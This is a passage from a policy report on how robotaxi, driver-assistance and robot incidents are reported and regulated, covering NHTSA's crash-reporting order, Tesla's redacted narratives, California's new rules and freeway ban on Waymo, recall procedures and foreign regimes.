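Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a red light when the car behind rolls into it at 3 mph. Nobody is hurt, and the repair will cost $600. Until June 2025, the operator had to report this crash the following month because the order had no minimum for damage. The operator no longer has to report it, because the damage is below $1,000 and the robotaxi was the vehicle struck.

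The operator would have to report the $600 scrape if the details were slightly different. If the bumper held a sensor and the bill came to $1,400, the report would be due by the 15th of the next month. The same deadline would apply if the damage were still $600 but the robotaxi had rolled backwards into the car. If the other driver had gone to hospital with a sore neck, the operator would have five days to report.

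In AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), state officials objected to the new reporting threshold. They argued that a robotaxi that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a defect even if the other driver caused the collision, and that patterns of minor failures can give early warning of serious ones. AAMVA overstated the exemption by saying that a crash must be reported only if the damage is expensive and the robotaxi is at fault, when either is enough. But its concern is reasonable for crashes with inexpensive damage. If an update made a fleet brake for shadows, the first sign might be a series of minor rear-end collisions, most of which the operator would not legally have to report.

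NHTSA replied that it had learned from thousands of reports that minor scrapes seldom help identify defects. That is probably true of most minor scrapes, since other drivers so often run into stationary robotaxis. But crash totals from before and after June 2025 are not comparable, because the reporting threshold changed. A fall in a company's reports that summer could be due entirely to the new threshold.

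### The order's status and its cost

The order runs until April 2028, three years from its last amendment. Collecting reports under it requires separate approval from the White House budget office, which last granted that approval in March 2023, for three years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in March, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection. By late May it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one, so the approval had apparently lapsed. Under federal law, nobody has to answer an agency's request for information that lacks a valid control number, and a company accused of missing a report during the gap might use this as a defence. Companies still kept filing reports, including one from Tesla about a crash in Dallas in September 2026.

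NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, each taking about two hours. It estimates that reporting will take 19,208 hours in total, down from 31,319 under the previous version, and cost $2.43 million, or about $22,000 per company.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, called the estimate far too low because its members have to check every crash they hear about, including those they don't end up reporting. Its members received about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. If checking each one took an hour at NHTSA's average wage, the checks would add $2.3 million and nearly double the total. Spread over the 15.7 million new vehicles that Americans buy in a year, the total would still be about 30 cents per vehicle.

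### Events that never become reports

The order did not require companies to report some of the most revealing failures of 2025 and 2026. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals, but this did not cause a crash. The order also does not cover a passenger who is hurt when a robotaxi brakes hard without hitting anything, or an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

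The public learned of these events in less dependable ways. School bus cameras recorded some of them. The allegation that Tesla's robotaxis speed through school zones reached NHTSA in a petition with three links to videos. Companies have a separate legal duty to report safety defects, which is why recall notices list Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes. But a company must first conclude that it has a defect, and Avride did so only after NHTSA asked questions.

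Even serious crashes can go unreported for weeks if a company doesn't hear of them. Consumer Reports (2026) described two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when NTSB investigators called after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. NHTSA answered that a company must act on information from any source, but this does not require the company to look for crashes. A carmaker that monitors its vehicles closely will therefore report more crashes than one that doesn't. Robotaxi operators monitor their cars continuously, so they have less excuse for missing a crash.

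The lack of mileage data is the biggest obstacle to comparing companies. In one release of the federal data, motoring journalist Noah Washington counted 697 incidents from Waymo and 18 from Tesla. Those counts alone don't show whether Tesla's cars crashed less often per mile or drove fewer miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so it could stop or change the breakdown at any time.

NHTSA has declined to require companies to report mileage. It says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage once it investigates. But a crash rate is often what would justify an investigation. Without mileage, a reader of the reports can't tell whether ten sideswipes happened over 20 million miles, which may be bad luck, or over 200,000, which would be alarming.

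### Tesla's withheld descriptions

Each crash report includes a narrative, a short account of what happened. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the narrative, the software version and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. For nearly a year Tesla withheld every robotaxi narrative in full, while Waymo, Zoox and Avride published theirs.

Tesla has since made its crash narratives public, but only for robotaxis. It refiled those reports in May 2026 with the narratives included, and its report on the September crash in Dallas was also public. In May it was still withholding the narratives for driver-assistance crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. In *Tracking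 the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Electrek tries to match such reports to local news stories one by one.

Electrek reported that Tesla had argued publication would harm it financially, because rivals could use the narratives to judge its progress. The argument has some merit. A detailed account of how software handled an unusual junction might help a competitor, and federal law forbids NHTSA to release genuine trade secrets. Confidentiality may also encourage engineers to write more frankly. NHTSA receives the full text, so Washington was wrong to suggest that redaction prevents the agency from finding patterns.

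None of that justifies withholding a whole narrative. The order requires companies to mark only the specific words they want protected, and "the car hit a fence" reveals nothing about a neural network. Waymo and Zoox compete in the same market and publish far more. The released narratives also showed that remote operators were driving in two crashes, which the rest of the form had not made clear. In July 2025 one drove a Tesla over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another drove one into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

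The delay comes partly from NHTSA's procedure. Once a company files a proper request for confidentiality, the text stays confidential until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on it, according to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A deadline for that ruling would discourage blanket claims without exposing real secrets. IIHS (2026) wants NHTSA to go further and refuse any request to redact an entire narrative.

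### California and the trouble with disengagements

California has collected its own data for longer. Companies testing there had to report collisions within 10 days. Once a year, they also had to report every disengagement, which is when a safety driver or the system switches off automated driving. Journalists often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

Ranking companies by how rarely their safety drivers took over measured the drivers' caution as much as the cars' skill. Suppose one company tells its safety drivers to take over near every school, and they do so 100 times in 10,000 miles. A second company tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over five times in the same distance. The second company appears 20 times better, although its cars are more dangerous to be near. A company whose safety drivers never took over would get a perfect score, even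 if they weren't watching the road. The ranking also favored companies that tested on easy roads.

The rules that California approved in April 2026 drop these counts. A company now reports when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the California DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. This should exclude the precautionary takeovers. It may also exclude takeovers prompted by dangerous decisions like those Waymo's software made at school buses, because a company could argue that software working as designed has not malfunctioned.

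The other new reports seem more useful. They cover stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, though what a company must file depends on its permit, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. A violation without a crash can therefore leave an official record in California for the first time.

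These data may stop being collected. NHTSA wants to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules, and the carmakers' alliance would accept a national database only if states and cities were barred from requiring their own reports. A single national system would be easier for everybody to use, but one built on NHTSA's current reporting order would leave out mileage and near misses.

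### Robots: a rule for workers and a rule for owners

The United States has no equivalent of the Standing General Order for service robots. The order defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for use on public roads, which probably excludes a pavement robot even when it crosses a street. The boundary is slightly unclear, because NHTSA's list includes Refraction AI, whose delivery robots travelled in bicycle lanes. But if the Tallinn crash had happened in an American city, with a person driving the bus, the robot's operator would probably not have had to tell NHTSA about the injured passengers.

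Other rules apply to particular victims or products:

- American employers must report a worker's death to the workplace safety regulator within 8 hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24. The duty belongs to the injured person's employer, so a robot company need not report an injury to someone else's staff.
- Makers and sellers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This would cover a humanoid sold for use at home. It probably doesn't cover a delivery robot that a company keeps and runs itself, and the commission normally keeps such reports confidential.
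- In the European Union, manufacturers have had to report serious injuries caused by consumer products since December 2024. The same doubt arises over robots that consumers never buy or operate.
- Cities can require incident reports as a condition of a permit to run robots on pavements. Those conditions stop at the city boundary, and many state laws treat delivery robots much like pedestrians, who have no general duty to report a collision.

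These rules generally don't cover spectators at a show. If a hired humanoid kicked a child at an American shopping centre, as one did in Xinjiang, the child would not be an employee or the robot's owner, and the incident would not have happened on a road. The organiser would usually have no legal duty to report it to a safety regulator. The manufacturer might have to report it if it also sold the robot to consumers and the kick pointed to a defect, but a robot that kicks exactly as programmed may not count as defective.

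### Mileage and common definitions

IIHS has asked NHTSA to require every fleet's monthly mileage by location. The cost would be small for robotaxis, because operators already track their cars. If each of the 67 ADS companies that NHTSA expects to hear from spent two hours a month on it, the annual bill would be:

67 × 12 × 2 × $126 ≈ $203,000

That would raise the cost of the order by about 8 percent. Mileage is harder to collect from privately owned cars with driver assistance, but MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, used mileage that several carmakers had pooled, some of it sent by the cars and some recorded at dealer visits. The study shows that collecting it is feasible, although the readings varied in quality. The carmakers' own alliance complains that the federal data are of limited use without mileage, which is a good argument for adding it.

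IIHS also wants one record per crash, the injury scale that American police already use, and separate codes for remote driving and remote advice. Researchers now have to work out much of this from the narratives. Some companies have even reported a driver assistance system as an ADS, or the reverse. To limit the reporting burden, IIHS suggests full reports only for crashes that a human driver would report to the police, and a shorter form for the rest. That would also largely address AAMVA's concern about losing minor crashes.

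The alliance's priorities are instead to exempt driver assistance altogether and shorten the 30-second window to the five seconds used in a UN regulation. A five-second window would be a mistake, because a company would no longer have to report a crash if its system gave up control six seconds beforehand and left a startled person to respond. The alliance has a better case for a formal rule, adopted after public comment, since the order now covers a large share of new cars. NHTSA plans to write one and, according to the Office of Management and Budget, is also planning a separate rule on measuring the safety of automated driving. That rule might be a suitable place for mileage if the agency keeps it out of crash reports.

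### Near misses, recorders and a robot register

Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. People report because NASA can't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days.

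Software could identify robotaxis' near misses from their logs, without relying on anyone to admit them. One common measure is the time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 12 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 12 metres per second has a time to collision of one second. Regulators could ask for every event below a set limit, along with what the car did next.

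NHTSA objects to the burden of reporting near misses, which is reasonable if the reports keep their present form. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week had one near miss every 10,000 miles, it would have about 20,800 a year. At two hours each, the reports would cost $5.3 million, more than twice the cost of the whole order. Automatic summaries, with full reports only for new kinds of event, would be much cheaper. Requiring reports for a short list of violations would be cheaper still. If companies had to report every illegal pass of a school bus and every entry into a closed road, NHTSA would have learned about Waymo's faults without relying on bus cameras.

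Event recorders would help investigators after a crash. Most new American cars already store a few seconds of speed and braking data, but that explains little about what an automated system did. A useful recorder would also store what the software detected, what it planned and any instructions from remote staff. For a humanoid robot, it would store the commands to each joint and the moment somebody pressed the stop button. Because cameras film bystanders, the recorder should protect their privacy by saving only the period around an impact or fall. Access to the data matters as much as storing it. Cruise had the data on its 2023 crash and still gave regulators an incomplete account, and Starship holds the best evidence in the disputes over its robots.

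The first step is simpler for robots. Operators could be required to report to a public register any injury that needs medical treatment, any collision with a vehicle and any fall within reach of the public, along with hours of operation and, for delivery robots, the number of road crossings. The Machine Record and the AI Incident Database collect some of this information unofficially, but they depend largely on what reaches the press or a regulator. At NHTSA's figure of $253 per report, reporting would cost an operator with 100 incidents a year about $25,000 annually.

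That would be expensive for a small company. Lawmakers would also have to define a robot narrowly enough to leave out automatic doors and floor polishers, and choose an agency to take charge, because different agencies now cover roads, workplaces and consumer goods. They could sensibly start with machines that move under their own power among people who have not agreed to be near them, and exempt the smallest and slowest.

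## Who can restrict or stop an unsafe deployment?

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because of incidents that had injured nobody. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, could not have done this on its own authority, because it can make a company repair a defect but has no general power to order vehicles off the road at once. The US transportation department asked Congress for that power in 2015 and did not get it. How quickly officials can stop a driverless car therefore depends mostly on the state it is in.

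| Power | Who holds it over an American robotaxi | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Some states, including California | Keeps a vehicle off the road until the company supplies evidence | Tests before release seldom reveal rare faults |
| Permit conditions | The same states | Limit roads, speeds, weather, hours or fleet size | Officials must know about the problem |
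| Investigation | NHTSA for defects, the NTSB for causes | Obtains data that a company would rather keep | Stops nothing by itself |
| Recall | The company, or NHTSA by order | Makes the company repair a defect free of charge | The vehicles can often keep running in the meantime |
| Suspension | States that issue permits | Ends a service immediately | Stops the safe trips too |
| Liability | The courts | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Usually takes years and needs a victim |

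### From complaint to recall

Federal law puts the first duty on the company, which has five working days to notify NHTSA once it decides that a safety defect exists. When a company has not reported a defect, NHTSA can investigate in stages:

1. Screening. Staff look for patterns in complaints, crash reports and news stories. Anyone can also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA then has 120 days to grant or deny the petition. The one about Tesla's robotaxis in school zones is therefore due for an answer by about the end of January 2027.
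2. Preliminary evaluation. Investigators send the company questions and judge whether the problem could be a safety defect.
3. Engineering analysis. If they still suspect a defect, they test vehicles and study the failures in more depth.
4. Recall request. NHTSA tells the company that it believes there is a defect and asks for a recall.
5. Order. If the company refuses, NHTSA publishes an initial decision, hears the company and the public, and can then order a recall. The company can fight the order in court.
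6. Recall query. If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can investigate the remedy.

Companies usually file a recall long before NHTSA orders one. Avride filed one 14 weeks after NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of its vehicles. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how Waymo's vehicles behave around school buses. Waymo decided on a recall that December, and NHTSA's recall query followed 11 months later.

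The recall process can be slow when a company resists. In April 2023 NHTSA asked ARC Automotive, an American parts maker, to recall about 67 million airbag inflators that could explode. ARC refused, and in August 2024 the agency was still taking public comments on an initial decision.

Recall law also fits robotaxis badly, because Congress wrote it for companies that sell cars to the public. When Waymo recalled its cars over floodwater, NHTSA reminded the company in its acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), to submit drafts of its letters to owners and not to sell vehicles that break federal standards. Waymo operates its cars itself, so neither duty protects its passengers much. The company must also file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. The letter did not require Waymo to stop carrying passengers while it developed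 a final remedy.

The NTSB has even less power to stop a vehicle. It can demand evidence and determine a probable cause, but can only recommend changes. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticise the transportation department, which would be harder if the NTSB shared responsibility for the rules. The department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days but can decline them. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate those reports. Six years later, NHTSA had not made the reports compulsory.

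Courts act even later. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver assistance system. A verdict that large gives carmakers a reason to be careful. But when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, usually nobody has an injury to sue over.

### The gap between federal and state rules

Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, while states license drivers and write traffic law. This division works when a person drives, but it does not cover how well software drives, because no federal standard tests whether a car will stop for a school bus and a state cannot give software an ordinary driving test.

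State rules on driverless vehicles vary widely. California asks for evidence and test mileage. Arizona lets a company begin driverless service once it has submitted a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that its vehicles meet the state's conditions. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service. A company can therefore start in the state with the loosest rules, as Uber did when it tested in Arizona.

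NHTSA now plans to write national standards for driving. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would define "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, and wanted to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The plan resembles Koopman's proposal for federal driving tests and would be just as weak at catching occasional faults. The US Department of Transportation repeated the promise of standards in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* in September 2026, and also promised to remove "unnecessary barriers".

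A federal driving standard could also weaken states' authority over self-driving vehicles. Under existing law, a state cannot set its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. If NHTSA adopted an easy test for construction zones, a company could argue in court that California could no longer require a harder one.

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would stop states from banning automated vehicles if the manufacturer has a safety case that meets the bill's requirements, according to the law firm summary Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The clause covers bans on making and selling vehicles, so whether it would also override a state limit on freeway driving depends on the final wording and on the courts. If it did, California could no longer impose such a limit,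 as it has just done, on a company that had written a safety case meeting the requirements. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that the group had "grave concerns" about the bill's expansion of federal authority.

The bill's future is uncertain. It passed that subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026; Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In June the legislative tracker Congress Docket still listed it as waiting for the full committee. By then, the committee had approved a broader vehicle safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1.

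### Tesla certifies its own car

In Europe, a government authority approves a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet every applicable federal standard, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way.

NHTSA opened its audit with a notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), asking how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards do not apply to a car without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Suppose a standard requires that a driver be able to brake with a foot pedal. This could mean that every car needs a pedal, so a company whose car lacks one must apply for an exemption. Or the requirement could be meaningless for a car that nobody drives. Under self-certification, the company chooses an interpretation and starts carrying passengers, and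 the regulator may object later.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. This gives some support to the stricter reading, because the proposal would have been unnecessary if the requirement plainly didn't apply to those vehicles. But the agency may also just have wanted to remove any doubt. Morrison told Bloomberg that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, though some refer to one indirectly.

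NHTSA investigated a comparable case after Zoox certified its own pedal-free robotaxi in 2022. The agency ended the inquiry in August 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstration use, and Zoox agreed to remove its statements that the vehicles met the federal standards. The audit of Tesla could end in a similar compromise, in a recall or with no action. It will not establish whether the Cybercab drives well, because the standards Tesla certified against don't cover that.

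### What California now requires

California's 2026 rules set a broader test. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must do enough testing to satisfy the department that its system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" would cover the 2023 incident in which a Cruise car dragged a woman it had already hit. The application must describe the safety case, and the department can ask outside experts to review it.

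A company needs a new approval before it adds a type of road, an area, a vehicle model or different operating hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. For light vehicles, it must also complete at least 25,000 further test miles. Ordinary software updates are not on the list, which is a serious gap. The August 2025 release behind Waymo's school bus violations did not change where or when the cars drove, so it apparently would not have needed approval.

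Cities receive written notice of where and when driverless cars will run, but the rules don't let them veto a deployment. Emergency officials, however, have gained more control. Since July 2026, companies must answer their calls within 30 seconds and must direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an official's message. During the earlier San Francisco power cut, one dispatcher waited on hold with Waymo for most of an hour.

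Police can also cite a driverless car at last. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. The procedure is now as follows:

1. An officer who sees a violation confirms that the automated system was driving and fills in a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance with the alleged offence, time, place and number plate.
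2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers and can also hand it to a company employee who comes to the scene. Without a stop, the officer sends it to the company and the department within 72 hours.
3. The company forwards the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.
4. The department investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, it may lose its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

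A company that misses the forwarding deadline also risks its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The procedure sets no fine, but a series of notices for the same mistake could give the department grounds to restrict the fleet. That would hurt a company with thousands of cars far more than an ordinary traffic fine, which would mean little to it. But an officer still has to see a violation to issue a notice, so most violations on quiet streets will not lead to one.

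### The freeway order

The department normally has to give 30 days' notice before it restricts or suspends a deployment permit. It can act immediately for a few reasons, including misrepresented safety information, an open federal recall of the driving system and an imminent hazard. Instead of suspending a permit, it can impose milder restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, fewer roads, shorter hours or a person in every car.

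On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department found an imminent hazard in the cars' "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. A department spokesperson told KQED that the car that appeared to try to get round a police traffic break also contributed to the decision. The finding did not depend on a collision. The department judged that cars that kept entering closures would eventually encounter a worker, and it had good reason to, since Waymo's earlier corrections had failed to keep them out.

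The order bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing in driverless cars on any California freeway. It does not affect surface streets, and Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as Potter notes. Waymo needs new encounters with closures to show that a repair works, and having a specialist aboard makes those encounters less risky.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The department will review the evidence but has set no date for a decision. It has also not published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how many closures Waymo's cars must handle correctly. By early December, there was no sign that the department had lifted the restriction.

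Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, where California has no authority. The company said it was evaluating its performance and working with the state to resume, and that it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

Waymo could have requested a hearing within five days. The department must hold one within 21 days of a request, but one of its own officials presides, and the restriction stays in force meanwhile. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the public learned of the order only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. Drivers and road workers had an interest in knowing sooner.

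California's Department of Motor Vehicles was right to restrict only Waymo's freeway driving, because the faults occurred there and the company could avoid freeways. When the department suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, it ended the whole driverless service, which made sense because it could no longer trust what Cruise told it. The department could probably have gone further with Waymo once the company filed its November recall over closed lanes, because an open recall allows an immediate suspension of the affected vehicles. That would also have ended trips on city streets, where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

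### Britain, China and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself. Ministers must set safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than average human driving. An authorised company becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for it. Officials can fine the company, order changes or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime, and managers can be personally liable. If Cruise's crash had happened under such a law, its executives might have faced prosecution for the company's silence about the dragging.

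Most of the British system depends on detailed regulations that followed the Act. In June 2025 the government set targets of spring 2026 for starting small commercial pilots and the second half of 2027 for the full system. The pilots have their own permits. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, so London, unlike San Francisco, can refuse a robotaxi service.

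In China, national ministries decide whether a manufacturer may sell an automated model, and cities decide where it may drive. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 cars, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Robotaxis operate mainly under city permits, which usually allow supervised tests first, then driverless tests, then paid rides. Wuhan and Beijing introduced their own regulations in spring 2025. Chinese officials can stop a service quickly, but they rarely publish the evidence behind their decisions.

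UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers only automated lane-keeping on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. A broader draft regulation on automated driving would require an audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after release. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the main vehicle forum for a vote scheduled for June. Adoption would not bind every country. Governments in Europe and Japan recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement that the United States never joined. The United States and China belong to a looser 1998 agreement, under which a country that votes for a global rule must consider adopting it but can decline.

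### Permits for pavements, rules for machines

Delivery robots often need a city's permission, and cities differ widely in what they allow. In 2017 San Francisco limited the city to nine robots, with no more than three per company, and only for testing with a person nearby. Toronto banned them from pavements in 2021. Chicago has let companies such as Coco operate under a pilot programme. A city that issues permits can restrict robots to wide pavements and low speeds, require insurance and incident reports, and withdraw permission from a company whose robots block dropped kerbs.

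Many American states have limited this power. A 2020 Pennsylvania law treats delivery robots as pedestrians and allows them to weigh 550 pounds empty and travel at 12 mph on pavements. At that speed, such a robot would have a kinetic energy of:

½ × 250 × 5.4² ≈ 3,600 joules

That is more than 90 times the kinetic energy of a 40-kilogram robot at walking pace. City officials know which pavements are narrow and crowded, and a state that sets one limit everywhere doesn't use that knowledge.

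In the EU, national authorities can order dangerous products off the market. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to assess the risks of their robots, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, before selling them. Most manufacturers will carry out their own assessment, but an independent body must examine machines that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function.

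As a result, a humanoid that uses a learned vision system to detect children and stop a kick may need the outside examination, even though one that cannot detect children may not. The second robot's manufacturer would still have to address the risk to spectators, perhaps by requiring a barrier in the instructions. But the regulation does not license shows, so it offers little protection if an organiser ignores them.

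China does not appear to have a national permit specifically for humanoid robots that perform in public. Its industry ministry set up a committee in late 2025 to write standards for humanoids and published a framework in early 2026, but these are mostly plans for technical standards. Under general safety rules, organisers need police approval for events of 1,000 people or more. A small show like the one in Xinjiang, where a robot kicked a boy in the stomach, could easily fall below that threshold.

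### Before release or after?

Supporters of advance approval point out that pedestrians and road workers never agreed to take part in a trial. A fault in shared software can also reach thousands of cars within weeks, before investigators finish their first round of questions. And a company that wants a permit has a strong reason to answer questions, while one already operating can delay.

The argument for acting on evidence after release is that officials are bad at predicting rare faults. California approved freeway driving before Waymo opened it to the public, but the approval process did not reveal that the cars would enter construction zones. The new requirement of 25,000 test miles probably would not have either. Long approval processes also delay whatever safety benefit the cars bring.

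The incidents suggest that an approval process should concentrate on problems officials can find before deployment. Without extensive driving data, officials could have learned that Uber had no safety plan and had reduced its test crews to one person. They could also have asked Cruise what its car would do if it lost track of a pedestrian after a collision, and tested the answer with a dummy. The process should also cover software updates that change how a vehicle behaves around children or emergency workers. For rarer faults, officials need prompt data and the power to impose narrow restrictions within days, as California did in November.

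Delivery robots and humanoids should face more of their safety checks before release, because regulators have so little evidence about them afterward. A city that never hears about most injuries cannot wait for a pattern to appear before it acts. Its permit for a robot show should require a barrier and a tested emergency stop from the first performance. Before a delivery robot makes its first delivery, the permit should require the company to demonstrate that the robot waits when it cannot read a signal.
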